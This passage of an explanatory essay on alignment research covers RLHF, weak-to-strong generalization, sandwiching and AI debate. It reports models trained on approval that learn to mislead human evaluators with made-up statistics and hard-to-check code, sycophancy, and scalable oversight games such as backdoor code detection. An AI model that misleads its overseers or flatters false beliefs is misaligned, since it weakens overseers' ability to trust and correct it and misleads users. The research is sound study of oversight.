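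*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats coherence as a regulariser, a preference that stops a flexible model from fitting its data in a contrived way. The theory favours the behaviour to which the base model assigns the highest probability as a whole, because that behaviour also has the shortest description. If the theory is right, the method is only as good as the base model's grasp of which answers fit together. If most of its training text repeats a false belief about a drug, the false labels may be the most coherent ones. The result on misconceptions is encouraging because the 70-billion-parameter Llama sorted truth from popular error about as well as it did with an answer key, although people had already corrected those errors, probably in print.

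ICM fails completely on one task that the researchers designed to make it fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and in each pair of poems they labelled the one containing the word "sun" as better. Although a child could have labelled the poems correctly, the search did no better than guessing, because the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

ICM probably doesn't count under Cotra's rules, because it uses no human feedback. That seems perverse, since ICM is a direct attempt to answer her question of how to get the best out of a model that knows more than people do.

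### What reinforcement learning adds

A further sign that a model already had an ability is that it sometimes succeeded before training. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it has probability $p$ of solving a problem on any one attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts looks incapable if it gets one try, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries.

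Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to test the common belief that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches models to reason in new ways. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model, on 2,000 competition-style maths problems. Its scores on those problems changed as follows:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
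|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Training made the model about four times as reliable but slightly narrowed the range of problems it could solve. On similar problems it hadn't trained on, the single-attempt score rose only from 10.2% to 28.3%, and the score for 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

Other comparisons supported the same conclusion. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it could plausibly have written them itself. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's solutions let it solve problems that its base model could not. Yue and colleagues conclude that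 reinforcement learning, as people then practised it, made models better at finding reasoning they could already produce.

Some of this evidence is open to doubt because the model could have guessed some answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the researchers drew as many as 1,024 attempts per problem. That many random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right answer. To check for this, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of the seven such problems that the base model got right, at least five had a solution with sound reasoning, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

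*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes this objection. It proposes a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which takes the chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) into account, and argues that training on final answers also promotes correct reasoning. If so, counting only correct answers overstates the base model's ability relative to the trained model's, because the base model may reach more of its correct answers by luck.

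The narrowing isn't universal either. On MATH500, an easier test, all six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared produced models that scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). They also found a problem that a programming model could solve only after reinforcement learning.

Their training might also have missed harder problems because it drew only eight attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, eight attempts will include a success less than 1% of the time, and when they all fail, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Training on suitably chosen easier problems first could raise the success rate until the hard ones start to produce rewards. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) makes a claim of this sort in its title. Yue and colleagues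 leave open whether much longer training would surpass the base model. Their experiments in mathematics used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results don't settle what reinforcement learning does at the scale of the largest commercial systems.

Part of the dispute is about where to draw a line on a continuous scale. A base model gives some probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts it would write any proof. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 40% takes about 5 doublings, while raising it from one in a trillion to 40% takes about 39. Most people would call the first elicitation and the second teaching, but no particular number of doublings separates the two.

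### Elicitation as a dividing line

Demski's distinction describes what fine-tuning does to a model better than the criterion does. It counts two examples as alignment: getting GPT-3 to write the story about a frog, and stopping a model from storing three doses of a drug when it could have written the general formula. The criterion counts both as capability training, although in each case the model had an ability it wasn't using. The distinction also excludes AlphaGo Zero, as Cotra did.

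The distinction between drawing out and teaching does worse as a test of which projects are alignment research. If Yue and colleagues are right, a company that rewards its model for correct maths answers is mostly drawing out what the model can already do. Raising a model's score from 10% to 42% on problems with an answer key would then count as alignment work, and so would much ordinary product development. Requiring the model to outperform its overseers at least excludes most of this work.

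The distinction also excludes from alignment work anything that people have to teach the model. Searching inside Llama wouldn't reveal a stranger's taste for sun poems, so someone has to tell the model. Christiano's definition treats this as missing knowledge, like the assistant's mistake about apples. But Lambert describes the original purpose of RLHF as aligning models with human preferences, and most people who teach models preferences would be surprised by a test that classed all such teaching as capability training. Wen and colleagues also suggest a role for people, who would write the principles for an assistant and check that the model interprets them as intended.

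Researchers can't yet apply the distinction to questions whose answers nobody can check, which is where it would matter most. Hase and colleagues needed known answers to the hard questions, Wen and colleagues needed the bloggers' reports, and pass@k needs a way to check each attempt.

Evan Hubinger, another researcher who commented on Cotra's draft, would have preferred simply to ask people to get honest answers out of GPT-3. Cotra feared that this would lead to "ho hum work" on errors that people can easily notice, and Hubinger found her point persuasive. Her concern is a good reason to pick tasks where the model knows more than its overseers, and so is Demski's point that those overseers can't supply the answers themselves. But both reasons concern experimental design, and neither makes fine-tuning on other tasks mere capability training.

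## What training rewards when overseers cannot tell good answers from bad

A more serious argument for the criterion is that training a model to win its overseers' approval makes its answers better as long as the overseers can tell good answers from bad. Once they can't, the same training may only make the answers look better, and more of it may make them worse. If fine-tuning becomes a different kind of training at that point, a strict line might belong there.

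John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, raised this problem in a comment under Cotra's essay. He thought by far the most likely failure was that people would get "something designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". He expected any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback to be useless at best. At worst it would do harm, because answers optimised to impress the people training the model would also impress engineers and investors. Cotra agreed the problem was serious but expected methods that went beyond plain human feedback to produce more impressive results.

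Wentworth gives the example of a person who asks an AI system to design a fusion power generator. The system's design works, but someone could turn it into a bomb. The person would object if he knew this, but he doesn't understand what he wants in enough detail to ask the right questions.

The usual reply is that people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have produced. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but the answer 89 × 97 is easy to check. Leike claims that evaluating alignment research is also easier than producing it.

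But checking an answer can be easier than producing one and still be too hard. Checking by multiplication is also unusual because it never accepts a wrong answer. A patient reading medical advice has no such check. She may recognise nearly every good reply but also accept a third of the bad ones, and training will reward those bad replies as readily as the good ones.

### Two ways to win more approval

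Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and its overseers approve 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $t$ the overseers' approval rate for right answers, and $f$ their approval rate for wrong ones. Overall approval is

$$A = a\,t + (1-a)\,f = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.66.$$

Training that rewards approval can raise the approval rate by making more answers right or by making wrong answers more convincing. If wrong answers become persuasive enough to win 80% approval, the total rises to $0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86$ with no gain in accuracy. The model could also reach 86% by answering 93% of questions correctly, with overseers as likely as before to catch a wrong answer.

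| Model | Answers that are right | Approval of wrong answers | Overall approval | Approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 66% | 82% |
| More persuasive | 60% | 80% | 86% | 63% |
| More accurate | 93% | 30% | 86% | 98% |

Overseers who look only at approval can't distinguish the last two models, but people who act on the approved answers could, because more than a third of the persuasive model's approved answers are wrong.

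Which model training produces depends on how easy each improvement is to learn and how much it raises total approval. Accuracy raises the total more at first. An extra percentage point of accuracy adds $t - f$ points, which is 0.6 at the start, while an extra point of approval for wrong answers adds $1 - a$, or 0.4. Once wrong answers win 80% approval, however, a point of accuracy adds only 0.1, while a point of approval for wrong answers still adds 0.4. Where overseers share a false belief, $f$ can exceed $t$, so greater accuracy lowers total approval.

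### Readers with three minutes and programmers with ten

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in real people, using tasks with known answers to compare approval with accuracy.

In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 freelancers through Upwork and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

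The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about arguments of this type and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that the students mostly wrote a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

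| Before and after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed. The bottom row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so easier questions don't explain why the trained model did better there. With the task-specific reward, people chose the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, more than the 50% expected from guessing.

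The evaluators were still trying, since readers used the full three minutes with both models and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. But the trained model's made-up evidence was more convincing, such as statistics attributed to named researchers, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. In one case it wrote a program with nested loops and no separate functions, which passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its tidier layout made its mistake easy to find.

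When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. They also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance in their study.

### A dispute over the result

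Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had hoped to build on this study, but after rerunning part of it they concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that much of the effect might come from faults in the training code. They found that the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o compared the cut passages with the full ones and judged that between 86% and 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models scored arguments with access to the question and the two possible answers, but not the passage.

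So the model usually could not identify the right answer, and neither could the reward model. In the notation above, $t$ and $f$ were nearly equal for the reward model, so accuracy added almost nothing to the reward. In the rerun, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages to both models, switched to a newer Llama that could handle longer texts, and let it reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original study, it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy remained close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to have depended on the older model or its way of answering as well as on the missing text.

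They tested one of the three settings and didn't repeat the work with human evaluators. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect in that task. They also don't doubt that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on their users' ratings rather than paid annotators' ratings.

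*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said that many companies also cut off long texts because they can't afford to train on them, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. But even a hurried reader can look up a paragraph, and the original paper didn't mention that the reward model couldn't.

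The study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but better evidence about an extreme case in which the reward contains almost no information about which answer is right. Training against that reward produced arguments that fooled people who had the passage in front of them, even though the model had mostly been trained without the relevant part of it. So a model can mislead its overseers without knowing more than they do.

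Even a reward that is always correct can make answers harder to check. Leike described an experiment at OpenAI in which a model solved school maths problems and people had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers rewarded only correctness, people's judgements became less accurate as training went on. In a second setup, the researchers trained one model to write correct solutions that would convince a small checking model, another to write convincing wrong solutions, and the checker to tell them apart. With the same problems, model family and time limit, people's accuracy then rose and they needed less time, but the model solved fewer problems than it probably could have.

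### Weak models in place of people

Experiments with human overseers are slow and expensive. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a small model. This work at OpenAI had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. These weak labels contain the small model's mistakes.
2. Fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on the weak labels.
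3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate how well it could do with perfect supervision.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how much of the large model's advantage survives the poor supervision:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

If the small supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is $12/20 = 0.6$. A student that copied its supervisor's answers would have a PGR of 0. The PGR is unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the correctly trained copy is small. If they score 78% and 80%, one extra percentage point for the student raises the PGR by 0.5.

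The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing in training as the smallest. The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, including ethics and common sense | above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions |
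| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% | first training on the replies without the preferences |

No method worked in every setting, but on the language tasks the confidence method raised the PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest model supervised the largest. It did this mainly by making the student copy fewer of its supervisor's mistakes.

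The weakest result, on predicting people's preferences, matters most for RLHF. Leike, who worked on the project, took it as some evidence that RLHF won't scale once people become weak supervisors. He added that people differ from small models, so this is only an argument by analogy.

Burns and colleagues hoped that the student would learn what its supervisor meant without copying its mistakes. To some extent it did, but when the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on the language tasks, but the researchers could find that moment only by looking at the correct labels.

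"Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision" uses small models supervising larger ones to stand in for people supervising superhuman models, and it identifies two differences that make its results look too good. First, a future model trained on human text will probably be excellent at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. A large model has much less practice at predicting a small model's mistakes, and in these experiments larger students copied fewer of them. Second, people had already written about many of the test subjects, so the student had probably seen good answers during its original training. Knowledge that only a superhuman system has won't have been written down by anyone, and may be harder to draw out. As a partial check, the researchers had AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervise a newer vision model that had never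 seen a label, and the newer model still did much better than AlexNet.

Another difference, which bears directly on Wentworth's objection, is that the small model labelled a fixed set of examples, so the student could not adjust its answers until the supervisor rated them highly. Burns and colleagues left reinforcement learning against such a reward model for later work. Their experiments show how much knowledge survives bad labels, but they provide little evidence about a model that learns to exploit its overseers.

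Later theory helps to explain when students surpass their supervisors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, a bound of the form

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{disagreement between them}.$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student disagrees with it by 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. A student that always agrees with its supervisor does no better than the supervisor. The bound depends on the analysis's assumptions, because a student can also disagree by making new mistakes. According to the same analysis, the main limits in classification tasks are the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and training too long on weak labels can hurt. That fits the fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed.

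### How far persuasion can outrun judgement

Neither set of experiments measures how persuasive the best current models can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with skilled people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

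The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2. After 43 of the debaters had spent about eight hours studying their transcripts and practising against the AI, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

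In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

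Participants barely noticed the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at just 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and one with 37 claims would leave about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read and reply.

These participants weren't grading answers or being paid for accurate verdicts, and political positions have no answer key, so the study by Hackenburg and colleagues can't show how often a careful overseer would approve a false answer. The researchers instructed existing models to persuade by giving information, rather than training models on participants' reactions. Still, their results suggest that a model trained on people's approval could raise that approval considerably without becoming more accurate. When the researchers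 contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline does little to help training, because overseers rate answers straight away and developers use the ratings long before the overseers have had time to reconsider.

The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, but there is no evidence that it disappeared above some level of knowledge. Limiting message length reduced the advantage more. Developers could easily impose such a limit when they collect ratings, though they would lose some useful detail.

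### Whether the change is sharp

A strict criterion needs a sharp change to justify it, and the mathematics of RLHF does allow for one. One can solve exactly for the reply probabilities that maximise the RLHF objective:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give the pregnant patient a correct reply and a persuasive wrong one. After training, if these are the only two replies, the probability of the wrong one depends on the difference between their rewards and on $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model:

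| Reward of wrong reply minus reward of correct reply | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 48% | 27% | 0.005% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.1 | 52% | 73% | 99.995% |

A small change in the overseers' opinion has little effect when the penalty is strong, but when the penalty is weak, it replaces a model that nearly always gives the correct reply with one that nearly always misleads. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) develops a theory of such jumps and offers the study by Wen's team as an example from RLHF, because approval rose by 9.4 points in one setting while accuracy fell by 1.8. In that same setting, Chandna and colleagues found a large gain in accuracy after correcting the code. Their finding doesn't affect the mathematics, but the example no longer supports the theory well.

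Where training does jump from rewarding right answers to rewarding wrong ones, the jump is on a single question. Overseers may prefer a wrong reply about antibiotics in pregnancy and a right one about sprained ankles. As models improve and the questions get harder, overseers will start to favour wrong answers on some questions long before others. If they do so on 2% of a model's medical questions this year and 5% next year, the fine-tuning has not changed in kind. The change also looks gradual in experiments with weak supervisors. Across a very wide range of model sizes, the PGR rose with student size on language tasks and fell on chess puzzles, and there was no size at which supervision suddenly stopped working.

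The point at which training begins to reward wrong answers also differs from the point at which a model can outperform its overseers. Sycophancy, for example, means endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies it partly by having a model write $N$ replies and keeping the one with the highest reward, where a larger $N$ means stronger optimisation. Suppose the pregnant patient writes that cranberry juice will cure her infection, 10% of the model's replies agree, and a reward model trained on patients' ratings always prefers agreement. The chance that the chosen reply agrees with her is

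$$1 - 0.9^N,$$

which is 10% for one reply, 34% for four and 81% for sixteen. This would happen just as readily with a model that knew no more about infections than she does. A doctor could label every one of those replies correctly.

The language tasks in the weak-to-strong experiments show the reverse. The student could do far better than its supervisor, and ordinary training on the supervisor's labels still improved it. Whether training rewards good answers therefore depends on how the overseers' mistakes compare with what the model can learn to produce, and on how hard the developers optimise. Training is more likely to reward bad answers when the model outperforms its overseers, mostly because they will miss more of its errors, but outperforming them is neither necessary nor sufficient for this to happen.

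## Sandwiching as a test of whether weaker overseers can succeed

If people with no medical training try to teach a model which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy, their own ratings can't show whether they succeeded. Cotra proposed keeping doctors out of the training and having them grade the result. She called this sandwiching because the model's ability at the task falls between that of the untrained people and that of the doctors.

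A full experiment has three steps:

1. Experts fine-tune a copy of the model with their own demonstrations and feedback. This copy sets the standard.
2. Non-experts try to train another copy to do as well, using any help that doesn't contain the experts' knowledge.
3. The experts compare the two copies.

Researchers can then report how much of the gap the non-experts closed, as in the weak-to-strong experiments but with people in place of the small model. Sandwiching creates the situation the criterion describes, in which a model can outperform its overseers, while keeping experts available who can tell whether a persuasive answer is good.

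In the first of three versions Cotra sketched, software engineers train a model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles, and then people who can't program try to match the engineers. These people can run a program and check whether the output looks right, but they might accept a program that merely stored three doses of a drug. In another version, people who know very little about economics or physics train a model to give long answers to questions about that subject.

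The third version is translation between English and French, with trainers who speak only one of the languages and have at most a dictionary for the other. An English speaker could have the model translate its French back into English and check whether the meaning had changed. But if the model misunderstood a word in the same way in both directions, the English would look correct even though the French was wrong.

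Cotra expected success to require a combination of methods. Researchers could split up questions, have models summarise papers or explain themselves, train the non-experts better, and learn to separate the non-experts' good judgements from the noise.

The design also raises a difficulty for the criterion. The non-experts' training run meets it, but the experts' run doesn't, because the experts are better at the task than the model. Yet if the experiment succeeds completely, the two runs produce equally good models. The alignment work lies in finding a way to supervise without experts, and researchers need the experts' run to tell whether they have found one. The criterion would nevertheless class that half of the experiment as mere capability training.

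### Keeping the experts out

Wentworth found sandwiching the most promising part of Cotra's essay, but he expected many readers to miss the requirement that makes it interesting, which is that the experts and any data from them must be "completely and totally absent" from the training process. Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasised this more. The requirement doesn't cover the base model's pretraining data. Doctors wrote much of the text about antibiotics that GPT-3 was trained on, and sandwiching aims to draw out that knowledge without consulting them again.

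Experts can still influence the result through the final marking. Imagine that a team tries 20 worthless methods, and that each has a 5% chance of looking successful when the experts mark it. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

A team that keeps trying until the experts approve has used the experts' judgement to choose its method, even if no expert labelled a training example. Yudkowsky similarly thought sandwiching could give a real check only if researchers didn't try too many times or use too capable a system.

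*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the work as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it does the task well, and then experts grade the results. In the outer loop, researchers revise the method and start again. The aim is a method that lets non-experts succeed in the inner loop on the first attempt without anyone grading the results, because nobody will be able to grade systems that surpass all experts.

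They also define alignment in a way that suits such experiments. A model is capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on good examples, would make it perform well. It is misaligned if it is capable in this sense but does poorly when simply asked to do the task. This definition doesn't mention overseers, so a model could be misaligned on a task that anyone can label.

### People with an unreliable assistant

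Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran a simplified experiment to find out whether existing models and tasks were suitable for sandwiching. Their participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot with 52 billion parameters. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, a set of hard questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to answer.

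| Share of answers that were right | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people voting | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, one person closed 55% of the gap between unaided performance and estimated expert performance on exam questions, and 63% on story questions. Participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option separately and cleared the conversation in between, so that the model's answers wouldn't be biased toward what it had said earlier. For the story questions, they asked for quotations and checked them against the text.

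The assistant also made people overconfident. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right, so about 16 were wrong. In a real case, people would have no answer key to identify the wrong ones.

On exam questions, voting added 8.8 percentage points when participants didn't have the model and 2.6 when they did, as one would expect if they had picked up the same mistakes from the same assistant. On the stories, however, voting added 1.4 points without the model and 9.2 with it. Both patterns are uncertain because there were only four voters and 100 questions.

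The experiment left out the parts of Cotra's design that matter most for the criterion. Bowman and colleagues didn't fine-tune the model, used an answer key instead of experts, and showed participants the correct answer after each question. Participants learned little about the subjects from these answers, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves. But they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, which overseers without an answer key can't do. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants on each task for doing too well without the model. Sandwiching requires participants who perform worse than the experts, but excluding those who don't makes it harder to see when the model fails to help.

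### Two debaters and a judge

A person questioning a single model has to think of the right questions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges, which gives each system a reason to expose the other's false claims. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, training systems to win such debates should reward honesty.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. They used the story questions again, but the judge never saw the story. The debaters had read it and could show short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one.

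For comparison, the researchers used "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. They intended it to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a model argues convincingly for something its labelers can't check.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then used language models as debaters, with both people and models as judges. The two studies found the following:

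| Judges' accuracy | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human debaters, human judges | 84% | 74% | 50% (chance) |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 debaters, human judges | 78% | 80% | 50% (chance) |
| Khan and colleagues: model debaters, human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues: model debaters, model judges | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Human advisers were more skilled than GPT-4, but judges did worse with them. To see why, let $t$ be the share of honest advisers whom judges believe and $f$ the share of dishonest ones. If half the advisers are honest, the judges' accuracy is

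$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-f).$$

With GPT-4 as the adviser, $t$ was 74% and $f$ only 13%, for an overall accuracy of about 80%. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, and judges often caught it. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judges 40% of the time, so their overall accuracy of 74% implies that $t$ was about 88%. The human advisers, who were more skilled, were therefore more convincing than GPT-4 by about 14 points when honest and 27 when dishonest.

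The comparison with consultancy favors debate because the human advisers were wrong half the time, and few people would keep an adviser like that. If the advisers had been right 90% of the time and the judges had behaved the same way, the judges' accuracy would have been $0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \approx 85\%$, about as good as with debate. Judges who always believed the adviser would have reached 90%.

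Khan and colleagues also made their debaters and advisers more persuasive. A model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model kept the one it thought would most impress a judge. Judges became less accurate when advisers were more persuasive, as expected from the previous section's account of training for approval. But they became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. This is the most encouraging result for Cotra's project so far, since choosing the more persuasive argument doesn't require knowing the right answer.

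To keep the answer key away from their human judges, the researchers selected them by how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, not by accuracy, and gave them no feedback after the initial training. But the debaters had only a narrow advantage, which was access to a text that the judges lacked. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story, and the judge could not have found out. The debaters had also been through RLHF, which may have made them worse at lying than a system with its own aims would be.

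*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, extended the comparison to more tasks, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, but on other tasks the result varied.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

People who oversee medical advice often already have opinions about it, unlike judges of an unfamiliar story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser lowered accuracy more among judges who began with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

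AI judges may not benefit in the same way. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tentatively suggests that the model judges in Khan's experiment had more to gain because they couldn't know the answer in advance. It also mentions experiments on code and logic by Elasky and colleagues, in which debate had no effect when the critic knew no more than the judge. So debate may help mainly by giving judges evidence they lack. A debater could show a pharmacy assistant the line in a reference book that rules out ciprofloxacin, but debate might help less if the assistant already has the book open and can't follow the reasoning.

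The same study tested panels of judges made up of copies of one model. When most of a panel shared a false belief the researchers had induced, voting preserved the error and adding judges didn't help. This matters for anyone who hopes to replace scarce human overseers with many copies of a cheap model.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how success changes as the overseer falls further behind. They treated oversight as a game and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is $g$ points below the opponent's, the overseer wins with probability

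$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,g/400}},$$

which is 50% for equal players and 9% for a gap of 400. General ability translates differently into skill at each game, so the same difference in general ability can help or hurt an overseer more in one game than in another.

The researchers also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. More steps make each gap smaller but add chances to fail. Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeed together only 59% of the time. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates:

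| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for stronger systems. They come from a model fitted to games, so they aren't forecasts for any real laboratory. But they suggest that a method that works well across a small gap in ability can work badly across a large one, and that success in debate is weak evidence of success at finding sabotage in code.

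### Measuring judges and training models

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes oversight that produces a training signal from oversight where a person decides whether to accept one answer. Nearly all of the evidence above is about accepting answers. Bowman and colleagues left their assistant unchanged, Michael and colleagues measured human judges, and Khan and colleagues only selected among arguments that existing models had written. None of this is fine-tuning, so the criterion doesn't determine whether it counts as alignment work. The weak-to-strong experiments did fine-tune models, but without human overseers.

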